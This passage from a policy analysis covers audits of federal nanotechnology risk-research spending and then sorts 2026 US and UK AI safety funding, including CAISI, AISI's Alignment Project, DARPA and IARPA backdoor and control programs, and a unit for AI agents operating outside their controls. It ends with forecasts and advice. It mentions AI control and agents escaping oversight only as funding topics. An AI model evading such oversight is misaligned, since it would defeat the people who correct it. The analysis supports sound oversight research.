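The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy generally accepted the audit. Its director, John Marburger, wrote that the figures were "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and that his office had to rely on program managers' expert judgment. He doubted that more detailed guidance would improve coordination between agencies. NSF, which had most of the disputed projects, neither agreed nor disagreed with the audit.

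The long list of 246 projects drew harsher criticism. In *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, a National Academies committee found that most of them were not explicitly about risk, and called the government's assessment "highly misleading". The committee also thought agencies had an interest in justifying what they were already doing.

Officials answered in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009) that they had counted only the safety portion of medical projects, often a small percentage of the budget. They added that the FDA would be unlikely to approve a treatment without safety tests, so the work clearly informed regulators. This is a good argument for counting toxicity tests on a new drug, but a much weaker one for counting the research involving sleeping mice.

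GAO had recommended better guidance on what to report as risk research. OSTP never issued any, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented". When GAO looked again in *Nanotechnology* (2012), reported spending on risk had risen from about $38 million to $90 million in four years. But for 18% of the 2010 projects it reviewed, it was still unclear whether they were mainly about risk.

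Marburger was probably right that a $6.5 million error made little difference to officials who already knew the projects. It matters more to a legislator deciding whether the government takes a danger seriously, because the legislator may see only the total. If the share of mislabelled work stayed about the same after 2006, most of the increase since then was real, although GAO warns that agencies did not always report comparable data.

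### From an appropriation to effective money

Even a perfect count of projects on the problem overstates what a mandate achieved, because the agency might have funded some of them anyway. A simple formula allows for this:

effective money = appropriation × (1 − overhead) × share on the stated problem × share that would not have been funded anyway

Overhead here means the agency's own running costs. Universities also take part of each grant for buildings and administration, and an analyst can count this share as overhead if they do so for every program they compare.

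Suppose Congress votes $100 million for research on cloned voices. All the numbers in this example are invented. The agency spends 10% on administration, half of the rest goes to projects on the problem, and 60% of that money pays for work that would not otherwise have happened:

$100 million × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = $27 million

The last factor is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe what the agency would have done without the mandate. Start dates and each team's earlier work help. But Myers's findings suggest that most applicants will continue in the same field, and doing so does not prove that a project would have gone ahead without the mandate.

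Comparing total spending with earlier spending provides a cross-check. In the example, $45 million goes to projects on the problem. If the agency was already spending $18 million a year on such projects, spending rose by $27 million, or 60% of the $45 million. If it was already spending $40 million, the new money mostly replaced the old, even if the start dates suggest otherwise.

How much of the money counts as spent "on the problem" can depend heavily on the definition. A narrow definition might include only software that detects cloned voices during live calls. A middle one would add other ways to detect or label synthetic speech, and a broad one would include most research on voice security.

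| Definition | Share on the problem | Effective money if 60% is new | More realistic share that is new | Effective money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 25% | $13.5 million | 80% | $18 million |
| Middle | 50% | $27 million | 60% | $27 million |
| Broad | 80% | $43.2 million | 40% | $28.8 million |

If 60% of the work is new under every definition, the broad total is more than three times the narrow one. But a broader definition usually brings in more research the agency was already funding, so the new share should fall. An analyst should therefore estimate that share separately for each definition. With the more realistic shares, the range shrinks to between $18 million and $28.8 million. In this example, a politician who announced $100 million for cloned voices would be overstating the new research by a factor of three to six under any of the definitions.

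### What the count cannot show

This kind of audit measures what a program set out to study, not the quality of the research, so a badly designed toxicity study gets the same rating as an excellent one. The National Nanotechnology Initiative also warns that its list describes planned work, which may change as results come in.

It also misses unexpected or delayed benefits. Nobody reading an abstract about Gunnar Carlsson's pure topology, described earlier, would have marked it as research on data analysis. An analyst can repeat the exercise after five or ten years, using papers and products instead of abstracts, but by then the appropriators will have made many more decisions.

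Classification is a more basic obstacle. An outsider could not have applied any of these steps to the parts of TIA that moved to the intelligence agencies. Only cleared staff of the intelligence committees or an inspector general could do it, and they could perhaps publish the percentages without naming the projects.

Finally, the share of money spent on a problem does not show whether the total is enough or whether it went to the most important questions. The health department complained that GAO could have looked more closely at whether the funding was adequate. Counting projects by research need can help show whether the money matched the priorities. GAO sorted the 97 accepted projects by the government's own list of research needs and found 19 on how nanomaterials interact with the body's molecules, cells and tissues. It found none on how much the general public was exposed to nanomaterials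 from factories and products, even though more than 500 consumer products may already have contained them.

### Does counting punish good judgment?

Program managers can fairly object that the best research for addressing a worry may not look related to it. NIST wanted the auditors to give more weight to its work on measuring nanomaterials, which was reasonable because nobody can test the effects of particles they can't measure. A manager who expects an aide to count topics may avoid such work and choose projects with the right words in the title, and researchers would quickly learn to relabel their work to match.

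The solution is to count supporting research separately and ask the manager to explain which question each supporting project will help answer. The nanotechnology agencies came close to this with their two totals, but they published the larger one without showing how much of the money went to supporting work or giving an amount for each project. An explanation also protects managers who change course for good reasons. If Parliament had named a problem for ARIA, a count would have recorded the move to cybersecurity as money spent elsewhere, but readers could have read the agency's reasons alongside the count and decided whether the move was adaptation or redirection.

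Spending 100% of the money directly on the stated problem shouldn't be the target, because a program that spends 60% on the problem and 25% on tools that researchers badly need may be better than one that spends everything on the problem and lacks the tools. One low figure doesn't justify cutting a budget, but it is a reason to ask the manager how the remaining projects would help. If the manager can't say, the legislature has learned that some of the money may not be helping, which the total would have hidden.

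### Reporting duties that would make the check cheap

The annual list of awards suggested earlier for the IOGAN Act, with start dates and a sentence on how each result would bear on the harm, would save an analyst most of the work. The nanotechnology audits suggest several additions:

- the full value of each award and the part the agency counts toward the mandate, so that nobody has to guess about large centers;
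- a label that separates research mainly about the problem from supporting research;
- the agency's spending on the same problem in the three years before the mandate, under the same definition;
- a note of any change in the categories, with totals under both the old and the new ones for at least a year.

The agencies can produce most of this. They compiled the 246-project list when the White House budget office asked for it, and they compiled another for the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Listing of FY 2009 nanotechnology-related environmental, health, and safety research projects* (2011). But these were special requests, and GAO notes that in ordinary years the agencies sent the budget office only their totals. A 2008 bill that Maynard supported would have created a public database of such projects, but it never became law.

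Someone outside the program should also check the labels. An inspector general's staff could read every abstract in a small program. In a program with thousands of awards, they could read the abstracts for all the largest awards and a random sample of 100 others, then use the sample to estimate the share of the remaining awards that are labelled correctly, to within about ten percentage points. The agency should be able to dispute the ratings, as it did in 2008, but the auditors should publish both the original and final ratings. Congress should set the deadline for a month or two before appropriators write the next bill, because a list that arrives afterwards can't affect that year's money.

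## Where government AI safety money is going and is likely to go

Most government money for AI safety has not yet reached a project, so an outsider can only partly apply the audit used on nanotechnology. The American sums are small and unsettled. The British sums are larger, but most of that money is for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

News reports often don't distinguish between money that a minister or the White House has announced, a law has authorized, a legislature has appropriated, and an agency has awarded to researchers. An announcement is a better guide to future spending in Britain than in the United States, because Parliament votes on departments' spending plans every year and almost never rejects them.

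| Money | Sum | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| The same center, fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | Would be authorized by a House bill |
| US plan to use AI in scientific research | $5 billion | Announced |
| Four British security programs | £415 million | Announced |
| Two more British security items | £64 million | Announced |
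| Company support for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200 million | Pledged, in credits and services |
| First round of Britain's Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Awarded |

### What the AI Action Plan asked of DARPA

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies meant mainly to keep the United States ahead in AI. One item recommended that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness, together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. A robust model keeps working properly when its input is unusual or someone tries to fool it.

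The plan's reasoning was largely that relying on the most advanced models in defense is risky because people do not understand how they work. This concern is narrower than the fear that advanced AI might escape human control, but research on interpretability and control would be relevant to both.

A recommendation in a White House plan does not provide funding, and DARPA was already doing related work. Its GARD program had studied how to defend AI models against deliberate deception. AI Quantified (AIQ) was looking for mathematics that could predict when an AI system would work and when it would fail. SABER was to build a team that attacks the military's AI systems to find their weaknesses. All three programs began before the plan came out, so they are not evidence that it changed what DARPA funds. Counting the recommendation as new spending would require better evidence, such as a program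 that started after July 2025 and directly tested interpretability or control.

The same caution applies to IARPA. The agency started both TrojAI, its program on hidden backdoors, and BENGAL, its program on the weaknesses of large language models, well before the plan. The five AI programs it released in April 2026 are mainly about using AI to help analysts.

### A small center with a growing list of duties

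CAISI is the US government's main office for testing advanced AI models. It belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency, and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for six years. Obernolte called that "insufficient" for the center's duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but did not want the issue to endanger the bill.

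A permanent legal basis would make the center harder to close, and the unanimous vote suggests it has support in both parties. But even at $100 million, the bill would only authorize the money, not appropriate it. The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the center can hire. Obernolte proposed removing this cap but withdrew that amendment too. The cap could matter more than the dollar figure, because a center without enough experts has to rely on the companies it tests to explain the results.

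The committee approved several related bills the same day. One would have NIST run a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems, and another would have NSF support training for people who build trustworthy AI. A third, approved 29–0, would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This pilot program gives researchers and students computing power and data. Obernolte worried that without it, only large companies could do advanced AI research.

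### AI in the 2027 spending bills

Congress had not settled fiscal 2027 spending by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its bills on November 16. Its bill to fund NSF and NIST, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is a draft dated November 12, so its figures are proposals.

In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee groups AI with quantum information science and weather research as fields that "enhance American competitiveness". It does not give safety as its reason for funding AI research. An NSF program officer could fund safety research under that heading, since a reliable product is easier to sell, but would not have to.

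The bill includes more money for security. According to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, it would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, to keep advanced technologies from foreign adversaries. That is about 40 times CAISI's maximum funding for 2026, but the comparison is loose because the bureau controls many technologies besides AI.

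The largest American figure is for using AI in scientific research, not for AI safety. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee in July 2026 that the government would spend that amount. The money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall, so some of the $5 billion may go to existing research under a new label. An award should count as safety money only if its abstract shows a connection to safety.

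### Britain's October plan

On October 24, 2026, the British government announced a package of AI spending, four days before the annual Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under the heading "AI Security":

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for tracking and treating dangerous diseases;
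- an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models;
- £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and businesses;
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", including a £25 million fund for British companies.

These add up to the £415 million that EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported. The package also included money for chip design, British AI companies and research on jobs. By EconoTimes' count, the listed items come to £621 million, though the government did not present that as a total.

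The Budget provided £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI agents that operate outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cybersecurity in public services such as hospitals and schools. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole AI package at more than £700 million, but that figure includes support for British technology firms as well as safety spending.

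A month later the government used yet another total. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the Budget provides "another £500 million" for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The six security items come close, at £479 million, but that includes £165 million for biosecurity, which the description leaves out. The other five come to £314 million. Either the office included biosecurity without mentioning it, or it counted spending from elsewhere in the Budget.

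The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes support of "up to £300mn", two-thirds of it in kind. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Credits are useful to a laboratory that runs many AI models, but they can't pay a biologist's salary, and they probably cost the companies less than their stated value.

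### The AI Security Institute and its Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the UK's science department. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

The institute's budget is hard to determine from the October announcement, which omits the sum to which the £120 million is "additional" and the number of years it covers. The Prime Minister's Office mentions £200 million from the last Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget plan, but that money is for the same mix of testing and cyber defense, so the institute's share is not clear. At the exchange rate Reuters used in October, £120 million is about $160 million, or 16 times CAISI's maximum for 2026. If the £120 million covers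 four years, the yearly amount is about four times CAISI's maximum.

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of government funding for research on whether AI systems do what people intend. AISI launched it on July 30, 2025, with a fund of over £15 million, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organization that helped pay for it. The fund had grown to more than £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced grants to about 60 projects in eight countries. That is an average of about £450,000 per project, with individual grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon's cloud business also offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

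Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic, several philanthropic funders, ARIA and public bodies in Canada and Australia also took part. Governments paid at most £21.4 million, but the exact figure is unclear because the UK government did not give every partner's share. AI companies are helping to pay for research that may reveal faults in their own products. That is better than taxpayers covering the whole cost, provided the companies have no say in who gets the grants.

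In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. So the British fund most directly concerned with alignment paused in the same year that the government announced £415 million for security. AISI may spend part of its £120 million on alignment, and a year's delay would do little harm if a larger program follows.

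### The letter of November 29

The institute's directors then wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read out parts of their letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. Though this was "highly uncertain", they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

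The worry became a little stronger as politicians and journalists passed it on. The Straits Times attributes to the letter the statement that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. He had just read out a passage that called the prospect highly uncertain.

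The letter came a month after the Budget, so the October money cannot be a response to it. But the letter is a useful standard for judging that money because it clearly states the worry of the government's own experts. Most of the package addresses other problems. For example, a cyber shield protects hospitals from attackers who use AI, but it does not help people oversee a model more capable than they are.

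Burnham's proposals come closer. He wants an international agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. The first of his four principles is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and another is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. None of these has its own research budget yet.

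### Sorting the money by problem

The table sorts the six British security items, worth £479 million in all, and adds the Alignment Project and the American work.

| Problem | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | £154 million | Spread across many agencies |
| Misuse, mainly biological | £165 million | Part of CAISI's testing |
| Testing of models | £120 million | Up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026 |
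| Agents outside their controls | £40 million | Part of what the Action Plan asked DARPA to study |
| Robustness | No item of its own | DARPA's GARD, AIQ and SABER |
| Whether models pursue the goals intended | Over £27 million from the Alignment Project, partly private | Part of what the Action Plan asked DARPA to study |

Cybersecurity and biosecurity together receive two-thirds of the £479 million. That share is fairly reliable because the government described those items in some detail. The figures in the other rows are much less certain.

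AISI's £120 million is the hardest to classify. The Treasury says it is for testing, research and technical standards. Testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon concerns misuse, while testing whether it will deceive its users concerns its goals, and the same team may do both in a week. Research on models' goals could therefore receive anywhere from none of the money in the October plan and the Budget to a third of it, if all of AISI's money and the £40 million for monitoring agents went to that work. If a quarter of AISI's money goes to it, which is a guess, that would be £30 million, or about 6% of the total.

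The biosecurity row probably overstates spending on AI misuse. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments, which would help against an ordinary flu outbreak as well as a pathogen designed with AI. The lab is therefore a good investment whether or not the worry about AI proves correct. A stricter analyst might count only projects that study how AI models could help an attacker.

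No one can yet calculate the effective money either, meaning the sum that pays for new work on the stated problem, because the new programs haven't published a list of awards or each program's earlier budget. The sorting above relies on a sentence or two about each item, so it is much cruder than the nanotechnology audits, which drew on an abstract for every project.

### Six forecasts

The case histories suggest where the money will go next. The percentages below are judgments based on a small number of programs.

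| Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it by December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Security will receive more new money than research on whether models pursue the goals intended | 90% | Either government announces a budget that gives the second more new money than AI-related cybersecurity and biosecurity combined |
| Agencies will favor problems with a clear measure of success | 80% | Two independent readers find that fewer than half the projects in the largest new public program promise a score, a benchmark or a proof |
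| Most grants will go to people already in the field | 70% | More than half the project leaders in AISI's next large grant program had published nothing on AI safety in the previous five years |
| Researchers outside government will mostly study models well behind the best | 65% | Most papers from a large public program rely on a model that was among the three most capable when the experiments ran |
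| AI progress will overtake most programs | 85% | At least half of the public AI safety programs worth $20 million or more in December 2026 keep their original technical targets until they end or until December 2028 |
| CAISI or AISI will get a new name or official mission | 60% | Both keep their present ones |

Security has an advantage in attracting funding because politicians can point to the damage from attacks. Burnham spoke to the committee shortly after a cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, forced services at the work and pensions department offline. He also said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some departments already have the job of funding cyber defense, companies sell products for it, and it is useful even if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control. Even the new unit for rogue agents focuses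 on detection and response, which is easier to explain to voters than research on why a model acquires the wrong goals. The Alignment Project is the best counterexample, since a government body started it and persuaded others to join, but it would have to grow about twelvefold to match the £319 million for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

A government could have good reasons for this balance between security and alignment research. Attacks on hospitals are happening now, whereas nobody knows which alignment research will work, and money alone may not speed it up. Better security would also make it harder for a misbehaving AI agent to do damage.

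Program managers favor measurable work because it is easier to justify. IARPA needed scores to compare its teams, and NSF's safe-AI grants required evidence that suited robots better than chatbots. A manager who funds a benchmark can show a minister improving scores within a year, while one who funds a study of what it means for a model to "intend" something may have only papers to show. The Alignment Project is again the best counterexample, because it invited applicants from fields as far from computing as cognitive science. ARIA's social research on acceptable risk, which survived the changes to its Safeguarded AI program, is a smaller one. If governments accept the letter's claim that today's techniques may not be adequate for much more capable systems, they may become more willing to fund research on basic questions.

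Short deadlines favor people who already have a project in mind. The Alignment Project gave applicants 42 days between its launch and the first deadline, less than half the time NSF allowed in 2023. But the first stage required only an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to complete a full application with help from a research sponsor, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). The institute hoped to attract researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". A simple first stage followed by help with the full application is a cheap way to recruit newcomers, and probably a better one than larger grants. If most of the first 60 project leaders are new to AI safety, the forecast's probability should be below 70%. An analyst could check this in a few days by looking up their earlier papers.

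Outside researchers often need to look inside a model, but companies rarely let them do that with their best ones. Computing costs also push these researchers toward smaller models, and TrojAI's test models were far smaller than leading commercial ones. Work on smaller models can still be valuable if the results carry over to larger ones, but somebody has to check that they do. The forecast covers only researchers outside government because AISI, which is part of government, has priority access to top models. Confidence in this forecast is lower than in most of the others because the Biosecurity Lab's agreements with AI companies suggest that outsiders could get similar access, and a permanent National AI Research Resource would help them with computing.

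Programs fall behind AI because public funding is slow. The Alignment Project announced its grants almost seven months after it launched, and most of the research could begin only after that. AI progress also overtook TrojAI's tests and ARIA's machine-learning award. If AI companies keep using AI to build their next models, the gap will widen. The best counterexample is research that doesn't depend on any particular kind of model, such as the software verification in DARPA's HACMS program. Short funding cycles, like those in ARIA's cybersecurity call, should also help teams notice sooner when their targets are out of date.

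New governments like to make an institution their own, and "safety" has become a partisan word in the United States. Both national institutes replaced the word in their names in 2025, after a change of government in each country. Obernolte's bill would rename the American center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, this time under the same president. The best counterexample is Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, publicly credited Sunak with founding the institute, kept its name and gave it more money. The 60% also reflects timing. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and Britain need not hold a general election before that summer, so December 2028 is early to test the effect of a new government. A new name matters little unless the institute also stops studying certain questions.

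### Advice for drafters, managers and applicants

People who draft laws or budgets should give research on models' goals its own minimum sum. Otherwise it will compete with cybersecurity for money in the same budget line and usually lose. A US appropriations bill could provide that, of the money for CAISI, "not less than $15 million shall be for research on whether people can detect and correct an advanced AI model that pursues goals its developers did not intend". This wording specifies the harm and lets staff choose the methods. It would require a larger budget than the center has now, so the drafter would also have to win support for an increase.

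Drafters should also avoid caps on expert staff. If they fear that an agency will overhire, they can require a yearly report on hiring. In Britain, the Treasury could make its announcements far more useful by stating, for each sum, the existing budget, the number of years covered, and how much is for research rather than equipment or services. This would take civil servants an afternoon. Members of Parliament can ask for the same details about the £120 million in written questions.

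Program managers should expect the models they study to become outdated. They can commit perhaps 70% of the budget at the start and keep the rest for repeating the most important experiments on newer models. They can also negotiate access to those models before awarding grants, because a company has less reason to agree once the researchers depend on it. The agreement should cover what researchers may publish. Byrne, a senior MP, complained at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. A publicly funded team could easily face the same problem.

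If AI companies help to pay for a program, its managers should publish each company's contribution and keep the donors out of the choice of projects. NSF did this with the private money in its safe-AI program. People who understand the most advanced models often work for the companies that make them, and the advisory board that leads the Alignment Project includes a research scientist from Google DeepMind. A public rule on when such advisers must recuse themselves would protect both the program and the advisers.

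Applicants in Britain should watch for AISI's next academic grants instead of waiting for a second round of the Alignment Project under the same name. Writing a two-page summary in advance would make a 42-day deadline manageable. People new to AI safety should say so and ask for a sponsor inside the institute, since the first round offered that kind of help. Applicants should request credits as well as cash, and budget for rerunning their main experiment on a future model.

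In the United States, an applicant now has to satisfy political appointees as well as scientific reviewers. Applicants can reasonably explain how a project would help national security or American companies, as long as the explanation is true and doesn't change the experiments. Because agencies can end grants early, a team should plan to finish something useful in the first year and publish its data as it goes. A proposal should also include one sentence on what the government would do differently if the result were good and what it would do if it were bad, and an applicant who can't write that sentence should probably choose a different experiment.
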